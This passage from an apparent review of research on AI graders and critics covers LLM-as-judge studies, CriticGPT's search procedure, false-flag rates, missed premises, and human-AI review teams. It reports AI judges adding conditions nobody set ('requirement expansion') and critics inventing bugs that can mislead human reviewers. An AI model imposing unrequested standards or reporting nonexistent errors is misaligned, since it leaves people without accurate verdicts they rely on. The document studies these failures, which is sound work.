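Newer models also apply standards that nobody gave them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked 18 models whether a piece of work met a single written requirement. The models judged research reports and records of AI agents writing code. This is not step grading, but it requires a similar decision about whether something is good enough.

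Two groups of people separately labelled all 2,458 items. They agreed on 90.4%, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on requirements the work met and its accuracy on requirements the work didn't meet. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and people averaged 94.5%. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people averaged 90.5%. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same people's labels helped determine the right answers.

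Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' mistakes and found two main patterns:

- **Requirement expansion** means that the model adds a condition that isn't in the requirement, and so raises a false flag. For example, a report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, as the requirement asked. Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.
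- **Partial satisfaction** means that the model accepts incomplete evidence as if it were complete, and so misses an error. One requirement said that an agent must read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed this, reasoning that the agent already knew what was in the file.

Requirement expansion closely resembles o3-mini requiring steps that students could skip. In a proof, partial satisfaction would mean accepting an argument that covers only three of four cases.

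A model can be strict on one task and lenient on another, so a developer can't assume that a model chosen for its strictness will be strict everywhere. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding records, where it often treated optional conditions as required, but lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting in reports and more lenient about coding.

Telling a model to be strict also has mixed results. An instruction to pass only what explicitly and completely met the requirements raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the weaker models, by 11.8 points on a sample of coding items. It lowered the score of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points.

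The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that more of the errors come from the models' own tendencies than from the difficulty of the items.

The overlap is still higher than chance would produce, so combining models may help less than this result suggests. Suppose that "overlap" means the errors both models make as a share of all the errors either makes. If each model is wrong on about 8% of items, roughly their error rate on research reports, an overlap of 16.1% means that both are wrong on about 2.2%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.64%. The models therefore seem to make the same mistake more than three times as often as they would by chance.

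Some of the low overlap probably also comes from differences in strictness. A strict model's errors are mostly failing work that meets the requirement, and a lenient model's are mostly passing work that doesn't, so the two can rarely be wrong about the same item. To judge whether two models would make a good pair, a developer would need separate figures for the overlap in misses and the overlap in false flags.

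### Why longer critiques contain more false flags

A critic can also be more or less cautious about reporting possible errors. Some real errors look only slightly suspicious, and so do some sound steps. A less cautious critic therefore reports more of these errors but also marks more of these sound steps as wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a critic ranks four suspected errors by confidence, and their chances of being real are 80%, 50%, 30% and 15%. If it reports only the first, it makes 0.8 correct reports and 0.2 false alarms on average. If it reports all four, it makes 1.75 correct reports and 2.25 false alarms. It catches more than twice as many errors, but its precision falls from 80% to 44%.

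McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their work on CriticGPT, where the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. For example, the critique that caught the "/safedir" problem also listed the code's opening of files only for reading as a possible security problem, though the task had not asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues say that the critique overstates its other issues.

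OpenAI set this balance through CriticGPT's search procedure. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment, and the search builds and compares its candidates as follows:

1. It forces the model to start by quoting a passage, and samples four versions of what comes next.
2. The reward model scores these critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the signal that ends each critique, forces the model to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each.
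4. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds, which gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates.
5. It picks the candidate with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage quoted.

Without the forced quotation, the model might stop as soon as it ran out of strong objections. The bonus then determines how far the reward model's score can drop for each extra comment before the search picks the shorter critique. For example, if a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.4, the totals are 1.0 + 2*b* and 0.4 + 4*b*, where *b* is the bonus. The longer critique wins if *b* is greater than 0.3. The reward model learned from people who marked critiques down for invented bugs and nitpicks, so a dubious-looking comment lowers the score more and needs a larger bonus to offset the drop.

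OpenAI tried four sizes of bonus, which led CriticGPT to make an average of two, three, four or five comments. Adjusting the bonus changes the balance between catches and false flags without retraining, but it can't make a weak critic good. With the same search, ordinary ChatGPT became more thorough but never reached high precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance than any bonus size did, as a later section describes.

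McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training. Finding out would have required collecting data and training a separate assistant at each setting, which was too expensive. They also say the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs is still quite high, even with CriticGPT's improvements.

The measurements of nitpicks are less reliable than those of caught bugs, because contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it contained a nitpick.

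### How often people raise false flags

People also wrongly flag sound work, but few studies have measured how often. Estimates from ProcessBench's agreement figures suggest that a single expert who has the reference solution wrongly flags about 1% of sound solutions to grade-school problems and 8% of sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people without special training report errors in sound reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Of the workers shown an explanation in which models and two annotators had found no errors, 15.5% reported one.

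Some of those people may have been objecting to the conclusion. Half of the explanations in the study reached a verdict that contradicted the dataset's answer, and Park and colleagues included these in the 15.5%. People who disagree with a verdict may well feel that the reasoning behind it must be wrong.

Models in this study judged the same kind of clean explanations as humans did, so their results are fairly comparable. With a general prompt, models wrongly flagged 20% of the explanations, close to the human rate. A prompt that told the model to look for omissions raised the rate to 50%.

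In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They rejected 10% of the correct ratings and caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those off by two points to 55% of those off by four.

The contractors in OpenAI's study raised far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT, but they also wrote shorter reviews, which would contain fewer false flags even if people were no more precise. To find out whether people are more precise, researchers would have to compare the share of comments that are wrong, or have people and critics write the same number of comments.

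## Missing premises: errors that both overlook

Pairing a human grader with a model critic doesn't help when both overlook the same error, which seems most likely with missing premises. In their study of moral judgments, Park and colleagues gave people and models the same altered explanations, and both generally did worst when a premise was missing. The researchers first published the study in November 2025 and later revised it with newer models.

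### How the explanations were altered

The study used 400 everyday scenarios, each with an image, a short description and a label saying whether the behaviour is morally acceptable. A version of GPT-4 wrote 800 step-by-step explanations, half of which ended in a verdict that contradicted the label. The researchers read them all and had the model rewrite any that were flawed. They then made altered versions, each with one of three errors.

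In a made-up example, the image shows a man cutting a bicycle lock. The sound explanation is that the bicycle belongs to his neighbour and the neighbour has not agreed to lend it, so taking it is wrong.

- **Omission:** the sentence about the neighbour not agreeing is gone.
- **Contradiction:** a later sentence says that the neighbour did agree.
- **Invented detail:** the explanation mentions a crying child, but there is no child in the image.

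A model identified the sentences that mattered most to the verdict, and one of these was altered. A model then checked that the new version contained the intended error and no other, and versions that failed were edited again. This check slightly favours models in the comparison, because it excludes omissions that the checking model could not recognise even when told what to look for.

The 800 participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read one explanation, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

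### What people and models reported

Six models answered the same question about errors. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with three small open models.

| Share reporting an error | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 30–68% | 70–94% | 50–88% |

These figures overstate detection, given people's 15.5% false-flag rate on sound explanations. Answering "yes" does not show that someone noticed the inserted error. If unrelated objections are equally common in altered and sound explanations, the share of people who really noticed the omission is

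(39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5) = 28%.

The same correction gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details, so the gap between omissions and the other types remains large.

Part of that gap may come from the wording of the question, since a person who notices a missing step may not think of it as a "factual or logical error". Park and colleagues also suggest that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. When the researchers themselves checked the sound explanations, they disagreed mostly over borderline omissions.

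Repeating the check did not help models much. In five tries, they found only 42% of omissions even once. If the tries were independent, a model that catches 30% of omissions on each try, the lowest rate in the table, would catch 83% in five. The models therefore mostly miss omissions in the same explanations each time.

### What the prompt changes

Park and colleagues compared three prompts for a model judge. The general prompt asked the same question that people answered. The second defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to look for a missing premise that the verdict needed. The last column below shows the results after the same correction for unrelated objections.

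| Prompt | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail | False flags on sound explanations | Omissions, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% | 14% |
| Error types defined | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 74% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The revised paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the results for the six models. One passage suggests it was the prompt with definitions, but the limitations section and an appendix say it was the general one. The detection rates support the general prompt, because its three rates fall within the six models' ranges, while all three rates for the prompt with definitions are above those ranges. The headline comparison therefore shows what models catch without being told what to look for, and Park and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the models' ability.

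With the general prompt, the judge reported an error in 31% of the explanations with an omission and 20% of the sound ones, so it could barely tell them apart. A few sentences defining the error types raised detection to 79% without additional false flags.

The prompt aimed at omissions had a much worse trade-off. For every 100 explanations of each kind, it caught 11 more omissions than the prompt with definitions but raised 30 more false flags. It also missed more of the other errors, so the total caught fell from 276 to 252 out of 300. Most of the apparent gain on omissions comes from flagging explanations more often in general.

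Someone has to suspect missing premises before writing a prompt that mentions them. Park and colleagues call this circular, since the errors that most need checking may be ones nobody anticipated. This is less of a problem for missing premises, now that the weakness is known, than for error types no one has identified.

People answered only the general question. A short list of error types might have helped them as much as it helped the judge, so the results do not show that models respond better to guidance than people do.

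### Why an absent premise is hard to notice

To notice a missing premise, a grader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing, because the remaining sentences may all be true. A grader can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements, or an invented detail by checking a claim against the image.

Models can struggle to notice missing text even when they have the complete original for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5% on poems, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%. When asked to find added lines instead, all three scored about 99.5%. The added lines came from Harry Potter, which must have made them easy to spot in a poem, so the comparison exaggerates how much harder missing lines are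 to find.

Fu and colleagues suggest that these models miss deleted lines because of how they process text. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to find relevant text by matching against a "key" at each position. A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, so it has no key to match. Consistent with this, putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. But a placeholder would help a person too, so the result does not establish that attention is the cause. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

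A grader may also fill the gap without noticing. *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, gives an example in which a solution concludes from two facts that something is under control, but never cites the rule needed to link those facts to the conclusion. A formal theorem prover rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. They may have supplied the rule themselves, from the problem or from general knowledge. People probably do the same when an argument is about familiar things, which would explain why humans and models share this weakness even if attention has nothing to do with it.

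Models sometimes detect a missing premise but do not act on it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Reasoning models often detected the problem early but then reconsidered and kept working, and their responses were two to four times as long as usual. If critics behave similarly, they detect some of the gaps they fail to report, and clearer instructions may fix those misses more easily than misses caused by undetected gaps.

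### Agreement with the verdict and confident wording

People reported fewer errors when the explanation reached the verdict in the dataset's label, which reflects the majority view of its annotators.

| Share of people reporting an error | Verdict matches label | Verdict contradicts label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound explanation | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
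| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

It seems partly true that people check reasoning more carefully for contradictions and invented details when they dislike the conclusion. After correction for false flags, detection of contradictions rises from 53% to 75%, and of invented details from 49% to 70%.

The corrected rates for omissions, however, are 28% and 29%. People complained more when the verdict was wrong, but were apparently no better at noticing the missing premise. Each group had only about 100 people, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

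Omissions also did little to lower people's confidence. When the verdict matched the label, 42% of people shown an omission both missed it and reported high agreement or trust, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for invented details.

The equivalent in mathematics would be a solution with a correct final answer and a gap in the argument. A grader who knows the answer, as the labelers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* did, may be less inclined to object to the gap, which is a reason for caution about giving graders the answer in advance. But this is an extrapolation from moral verdicts, on which people often have strong views before they read the explanation.

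To test the effect of tone, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 add words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" without changing the content. When the verdict matched the label, 38.3% of people reported an error in the neutral version, 36.4% in the hedged version and 31.2% in the confident version. When the verdict contradicted the label, the rates were 62.3%, 61.5% and 52.0%. Confident wording therefore reduced reports by 7 to 10 percentage points, while hedging made little difference.

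The first version of the paper presents these figures as averages over the three types of error, but they match the other results only if sound explanations are included. For matching verdicts, for example, the average is 45.7% over the three error types and 35.3% with sound explanations added, the same as the average across the three tones. Some of the drop under confident wording may therefore be a drop in false flags, which would be a benefit. But Park and colleagues' breakdown by type shows lower detection for all three errors, particularly omissions, so confident wording probably also hides some real errors.

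### Missing steps in mathematics

In moral reasoning, there is no agreed list of premises that an explanation must state. In mathematics, a missing condition can make a claim false, and a counterexample can prove it, but whether a condition must be stated still depends on the problem. Dividing both sides of *x*² = 3*x* by *x* assumes that *x* is not zero, so it gives *x* = 3 and loses the solution *x* = 0. If *x* is the length of a side of a triangle, it cannot be zero, so leaving that unstated is good style and few graders would mind.

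*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded model-written proofs, gives its human judges rules for such cases. A proof can pass if it skips a step that follows without much reasoning, or misses a special case that is easy to settle. It fails if it calls a step trivial when this is not immediately obvious, or leaves out long algebra, even if it outlines the method. The models were told not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model that skipped one could not do it, whereas a human author would often get the benefit of the doubt.

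Experts also seem better than the crowd workers at spotting missing assumptions. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training and seven models graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university mathematics. In one problem about graphs, the proofs ignored a requirement that the graph be connected. Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts took off marks for missing assumptions, while models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. However, as in most proof-grading studies, the experts' own grades were the reference.

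The models were sometimes stricter than the experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 graded complex analysis proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, although Llama 4 Maverick graded combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts in complex analysis accept unstated steps in standard calculations, while models require them to be written out. The model in the teaching-assistant study also marked students down for omitting steps that the course let them skip.

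The same grader can be both too lenient and too strict about missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong about 13 of them. It accepted 10 that left out an important step and was too strict with the other three, two of which reused an earlier argument without spelling out the analogy. In *LogicGraph*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined several inferences: one of two things is true, and each implies the same conclusion, so the conclusion holds.

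Developers can write the convention into the prompt. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells the model to flag a gap only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. To prevent pedantic rejections, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead requires the model to re-examine every step it has flagged and lets it withdraw the objection.

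The evidence on whether such instructions work in mathematics is mixed. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used separate judges for different flaws. The judge that checked only for logical gaps agreed with human labels 96% of the time on a development set, while a single general judge agreed poorly on 80 examples. On the main test, the gap judge found gaps in 85% of solutions on average, so these results are weaker evidence of how it would treat mostly sound proofs.

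By contrast, Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing the marking guide barely affected the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts'. It was 0.69 under a guide that allowed steps a specialist would find trivial, and 0.67 under one that penalized the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The experts graded only by the first guide, so there was no particular reason to expect the second to bring the model's scores closer to theirs. The two results are also compatible, because naming a type of flaw gives a model something specific to search for, while a marking guide has to change how serious the model considers a gap, which may be harder to do with a prompt.

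### What the rates imply about joint misses

The joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance. Park and colleagues' rates by type are not enough to calculate the covariance within each type, but they do limit it. Two graders who each miss more than half of the errors must miss some of the same ones, and the smallest possible overlap is the sum of their miss rates minus 100%. The table uses the judge from the prompt comparison and counts every "yes" as a catch.

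| | People miss | Model misses | Both miss, possible range | Both miss, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission, general prompt | 60.6% | 69% | 29.6–60.6% | 41.8% |
| Contradiction, general prompt | 31.0% | 25% | 0–25% | 7.8% |
| Invented detail, general prompt | 33.7% | 18% | 0–18% | 6.1% |
| Omission, error types defined | 60.6% | 21% | 0–21% | 12.7% |

With the general prompt, a person and this judge would both miss at least 30% of omissions, even if their misses overlapped as little as possible. The true minimum is probably higher, because some of the "yes" answers were about something other than the omission; with corrected detection rates, it is about 58%. When the prompt defines the error types, the minimum falls to zero, and even the worst case is better than the best case under the general prompt.

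Because both graders are weakest on the same type of error, they also miss more of the same errors overall. If the three types are equally common and misses are independent within each type, both graders miss the same 18.5% of errors under the general prompt, compared with the 15.6% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. The difference would probably be larger if omissions were the most common error. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 found omissions in 36% to 42% of the explanations written by commercial models, but those models are now old.

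People and models may miss different omissions even though they miss them at similar rates. People may overlook missing premises that seem obvious to them, while a model may overlook those it can fill in from the context. If so, a pair would catch many more omissions than either alone. Comparing each participant's answer with a model's answer about the same explanation would show how much their misses overlap. The same test in mathematics would need proofs with inserted gaps, graders with relevant training, and an agreed rule about which steps a writer may leave out.

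## Showing critics' comments to human graders

A person and a critic may miss different errors, but a team benefits from this only if the person keeps searching after reading the critic's comments. In one part of OpenAI's CriticGPT study, contractors began with a review form that contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. Other contractors rated the finished critiques blind, as in the rest of the study.

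### One review, comment by comment

McAleese and colleagues show CriticGPT's comments on a short Python program that was supposed to encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key. The program used a cipher that also produces a tag, a short code for checking whether anyone has altered the message.

| What the program does | CriticGPT's comment | Status | What the person should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
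| Throws the tag away | Nobody can then check the message for tampering | True flag | Keep it |
| Imports the encryption library as "Crypto" | It should use the name "Cryptodome" to avoid a clash with an outdated library | False flag | Delete it |
| Passes the string straight to the cipher, which accepts only bytes | None | Miss | Add a comment |

McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. It is almost certainly the comment about the name, because the library does install itself as "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" is the name of a separate edition. The comment sounds well informed because the old library can clash with this one if both are installed, and a contractor who doesn't know the library would have to check the claim before deleting the comment.

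The missed error is more serious for an ordinary user. In current versions of Python, strings and bytes are different types, so encrypting "hello" with this program produces an error message. CriticGPT commented on converting between strings and bytes in another person's program, but not in this one.

The person's three tasks take very different amounts of work. Keeping a comment takes none if the person trusts it, and deleting one requires checking a single claim. Adding a missing comment requires reviewing the program as if there were no critic, or at least running it once.

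### What the CriticGPT teams achieved

People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, meaning that raters less often thought a critique had missed a clear and severe problem. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Critiques by people working alone contained the fewest of both.

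At a similar rate of false flags, the teams were still more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, whatever length bonus it used.

Raters' overall preferences do not show this advantage. On the human-detected bugs, they preferred the teams' critiques to unaided people's 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's to unaided people's 62.8% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that editing made the critiques either better or worse.

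How the contractors used the comments probably explains most of the pattern. They often kept a comment unchanged and often deleted one, but they less often edited or added one. This removes false flags without filling many gaps. For errors, the arithmetic is

team recall = (critic's recall × share of its true comments kept) + (critic's miss rate × share of its misses that the person adds).

Suppose the critic catches 75% of errors, roughly CriticGPT's rate on inserted bugs. If the person wrongly deletes one in twenty of the critic's true comments, the team's catch rate falls by 3.75 percentage points. To make up for this, the person has to find 15% of the errors the critic missed. This seems achievable, since the contractors caught about a quarter of inserted bugs on their own, but the errors a critic misses may be harder than average. It is therefore not surprising if a team catches no more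 errors than its critic does alone.

Contractors may also have had little to add, because the team results come mainly from the human-detected bugs, which tend to be easy. If CriticGPT had already reported the one serious bug in a short program, a contractor who added nothing was doing the job properly. Counts of kept and deleted comments can't distinguish that contractor from one who stopped looking.

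Every answer in that set contained a real bug. A hallucinated bug therefore made a critique worse, but the verdict that the code was faulty was still right. On sound code, a hallucinated bug could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the team experiment did not measure how often that happens.

### An earlier experiment with summaries

OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

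Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one by a person doing their best, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six people reviewed one summary each, so that every summary had one reviewer with help and one without. Reviewers with help saw eight model-written critiques, minus duplicates, starting with those the model rated most helpful. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it.

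People who saw critics' comments listed about 50% more flaws. For the summaries with hidden flaws, the person who hid the flaw also judged which critiques were valid.

| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With help, people wrote more critiques, but the valid share hardly changed, so the number of invalid critiques rose too. The figures imply an increase from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid critiques per summary, or roughly one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

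People also judged the summaries more harshly with help. They criticized 78% of the model-written ones, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically omissions, although people also found more serious ones.

Assisted reviewers copied about as many critiques as unaided reviewers found in total, and edited only 15.3% of those they copied. Their full lists were about 50% longer than the unaided reviewers' lists, so they must have written only about half as many critiques themselves. They would have found some of the copied flaws anyway, so this does not prove that they searched less, but it is consistent with the later finding that contractors seldom added to CriticGPT's comments.

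The 2022 models are far behind current ones, so their catch rates are only of historical interest. The design is still useful because it differs from CriticGPT's: a false comment entered the review only if the person copied it in, whereas CriticGPT's form included it unless the person removed it. A careless reviewer would probably pass on more false flags with CriticGPT's form and miss more errors with the 2022 design, but neither experiment compared the two.

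### False flags that persuade and silence that reassures

A critique can mislead a grader by including a false error or omitting a real one. In the encryption example, a contractor might keep the plausible comment about "Cryptodome" and, after dealing with two comments, assume the rest of the program works.

The effect of a critic's silence is easier to see in an experiment on code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and had 29 experienced programmers review the programs. The programmers started some reviews from scratch, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the programmers that it was automatic.

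Programmers who started with a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those with a review kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had reported. They reported more low-severity problems than programmers without a review, but no more high-severity ones. Even a complete list of problems saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

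So ChatGPT's review did narrow the programmers' attention. It is less clear whether this made them miss problems, since programmers who had the review did not report fewer serious ones. There were only 24 reviews per condition (72 in total), so a modest loss or gain could have gone unnoticed. Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than causing wrong results, so they are only loosely comparable to reasoning errors.

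In theory, a person and a machine together perform worse than the machine alone if the person relies on it completely. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves this for a setting in which an algorithm ranks some options and passes the best few to a person, who picks one. A person who treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth adds mistakes but no new information. Few people rely on a machine that completely, but the result shows why adding a human check does not necessarily improve the outcome.

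### How effort affects corrections

A person who finds an error usually has to write something about it as well. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of a small amount of this extra work. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emission figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI system's output, but the researchers had chosen them all and made some wrong. All the workers had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and half also had to enter the correct ones.

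The workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that also included age, attitudes and other factors. Overall, the requirement made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate, although the paper's abstract stresses the accepted errors.

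One table may have contributed to this. Its suggested figure was right, but seeing why required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of people judged it correctly. Anything that makes people object less will raise accuracy on an item like that, even if they don't think harder about it.

This finding matters mainly for whether graders who read a critic's comments add errors the critic missed. If having to type a number from a table discourages people, having to find and explain an error in a proof probably discourages them more. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another make the corrections. The equivalent for critiques might be to have one person check the critic's comments and another look for errors without seeing those comments.

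The kind of error affected how often people caught it much more than the extra work did. People caught 82% of misprinted figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. This resembles the gap between errors a grader can find by comparing two things and errors that require understanding a concept, although these workers were not specialists.

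People with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics caught more of them and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the attitude survey, so this result rests on 1,230 people. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three wrong figures in a row had a clear effect, though either might have made people more careful.

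The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. It can therefore show which people relied on the supposed AI too much, but not whether they would have done better without it. (The next section covers Google DeepMind's findings on over-reliance, which means accepting a model's verdict when it is wrong.)

### The Open Proof Corpus's check for bias

*The Open Proof Corpus* appears to offer more reassuring evidence. Its 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their country's selection for it. They graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. After the judges had graded several hundred, the organisers began to show them a short summary of each proof, with up to four possible problems that OpenAI's o4-mini had listed. The summary did not include a verdict on whether the proof was correct.

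The prompt told o4-mini to list anything it was unsure about and warned that finding nothing probably meant it hadn't looked closely enough, so the judges must have seen many false flags. They reported that the summaries helped them detect errors faster and better.

To check for bias, the organisers also had o4-mini judge the proofs and compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after the summaries appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias, which is a stronger conclusion than this result supports.

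The check would probably have missed a shift of two or three points in agreement, though across 5,000 proofs a shift that size would change at least a hundred verdicts. If the check used 400 proofs from before the change and agreement was around 84%, roughly o4-mini's rate on the corpus's test set, the margin of error on the pre-change figure alone would be between three and four points.

Opposite effects could also cancel, leaving average agreement with o4-mini unchanged while some human verdicts improve and others get worse. Suppose o4-mini lists a gap in a proof but, as a judge, rates it minor and passes the proof. If a human judge now notices the gap and fails the proof, agreement falls. Another human judge may pass a flawed proof because the flaw isn't on the list. If o4-mini also passes that proof, agreement rises.

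During the project, the organisers also added harder problems, replaced one of the models writing the proofs, and clarified the instructions, and the judges gained experience. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of the summaries or been mistaken for one.

The same problem affects the corpus's estimate of human accuracy. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

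(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5%. But two judges who read the same summary may overlook the same error, and they then agree. If this happened on 3% of proofs, in addition to the 9.6% on which they disagreed, each judge would be wrong about 7.8% of the time on average, and the agreement figure would still be 90.4%. Beck and colleagues make the same point about people who check the same machine-made labels.

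Most disagreements between judges arose because one of them had overlooked an error, so the summaries did not prevent misses. As a precaution, the organisers left the summaries out when o4-mini itself was choosing which proofs to submit for grading, since bias would have mattered most there.

Because of the double grading, a better test would have been easy to run. Each summary could have gone to only one of the two judges, chosen at random, and comparing their verdicts would have shown what the summary changed. A third judge could then have settled the disagreements to determine whether the changes were improvements.

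### Judging first and reading the critique afterwards

Graders can protect their own findings by writing down the errors they spot before they see the critic's comments. They can then add errors from the critique. If nobody can delete entries from the first list, the team's recall can't be lower than the grader's own.

How much this helps depends on the pair. The first pair in the table is the complementary one from the opening section, where each grader catches 65% of errors and both miss 6%. In the second pair, the critic catches 75% and the person 25%, as in the CriticGPT study, and their misses are independent. When the critic goes first, the person keeps 95% of its true comments but catches only a fifth of the other errors they would have found alone (these rates are invented).

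| Team recall | Complementary pair | Strong critic, weak person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic first | 68% | 73% |
| Person first, then accepts 80% of the critic's other true comments | 88% | 70% |
| Person first, then accepts 30% of them | 74% | 42% |

For the complementary pair, it is better for the person to judge before seeing the critic's comments, even if the person is stubborn. For the strong critic and weak person, judging first gains nothing here and can do great harm, because catching most of the errors depends on the person accepting comments about errors they have just overlooked. The main practical question is therefore how willing people are to accept such comments, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

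In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. One group saw an AI system's findings from the start, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the system less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing that the system disagreed.

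The AI system was more accurate than the radiologists, but the first group gained only slightly from it because they also followed it when it was wrong. The system's findings had minimal influence for conditions that threatened the animal's life. This suggests that people may be better at resisting bad advice when an error would be serious, but with only 19 participants, the study is only weak evidence for that.

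Other studies have found people more willing to change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the system's estimate, so someone who started at 40% and saw 60% would typically finish near 50%. They did this whether it made their answer better or worse, and time pressure strengthened the effect. These experts may have moved when the radiologists did not because a percentage allows a compromise, whereas a step is either sound or not.

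The review of earlier work in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) finds the same trade-off. Deciding first helps people resist wrong advice, but experts who decide first also make less use of correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that deciding first can improve how much people rely on a system without necessarily helping them tell when it is more likely than they are to be right.

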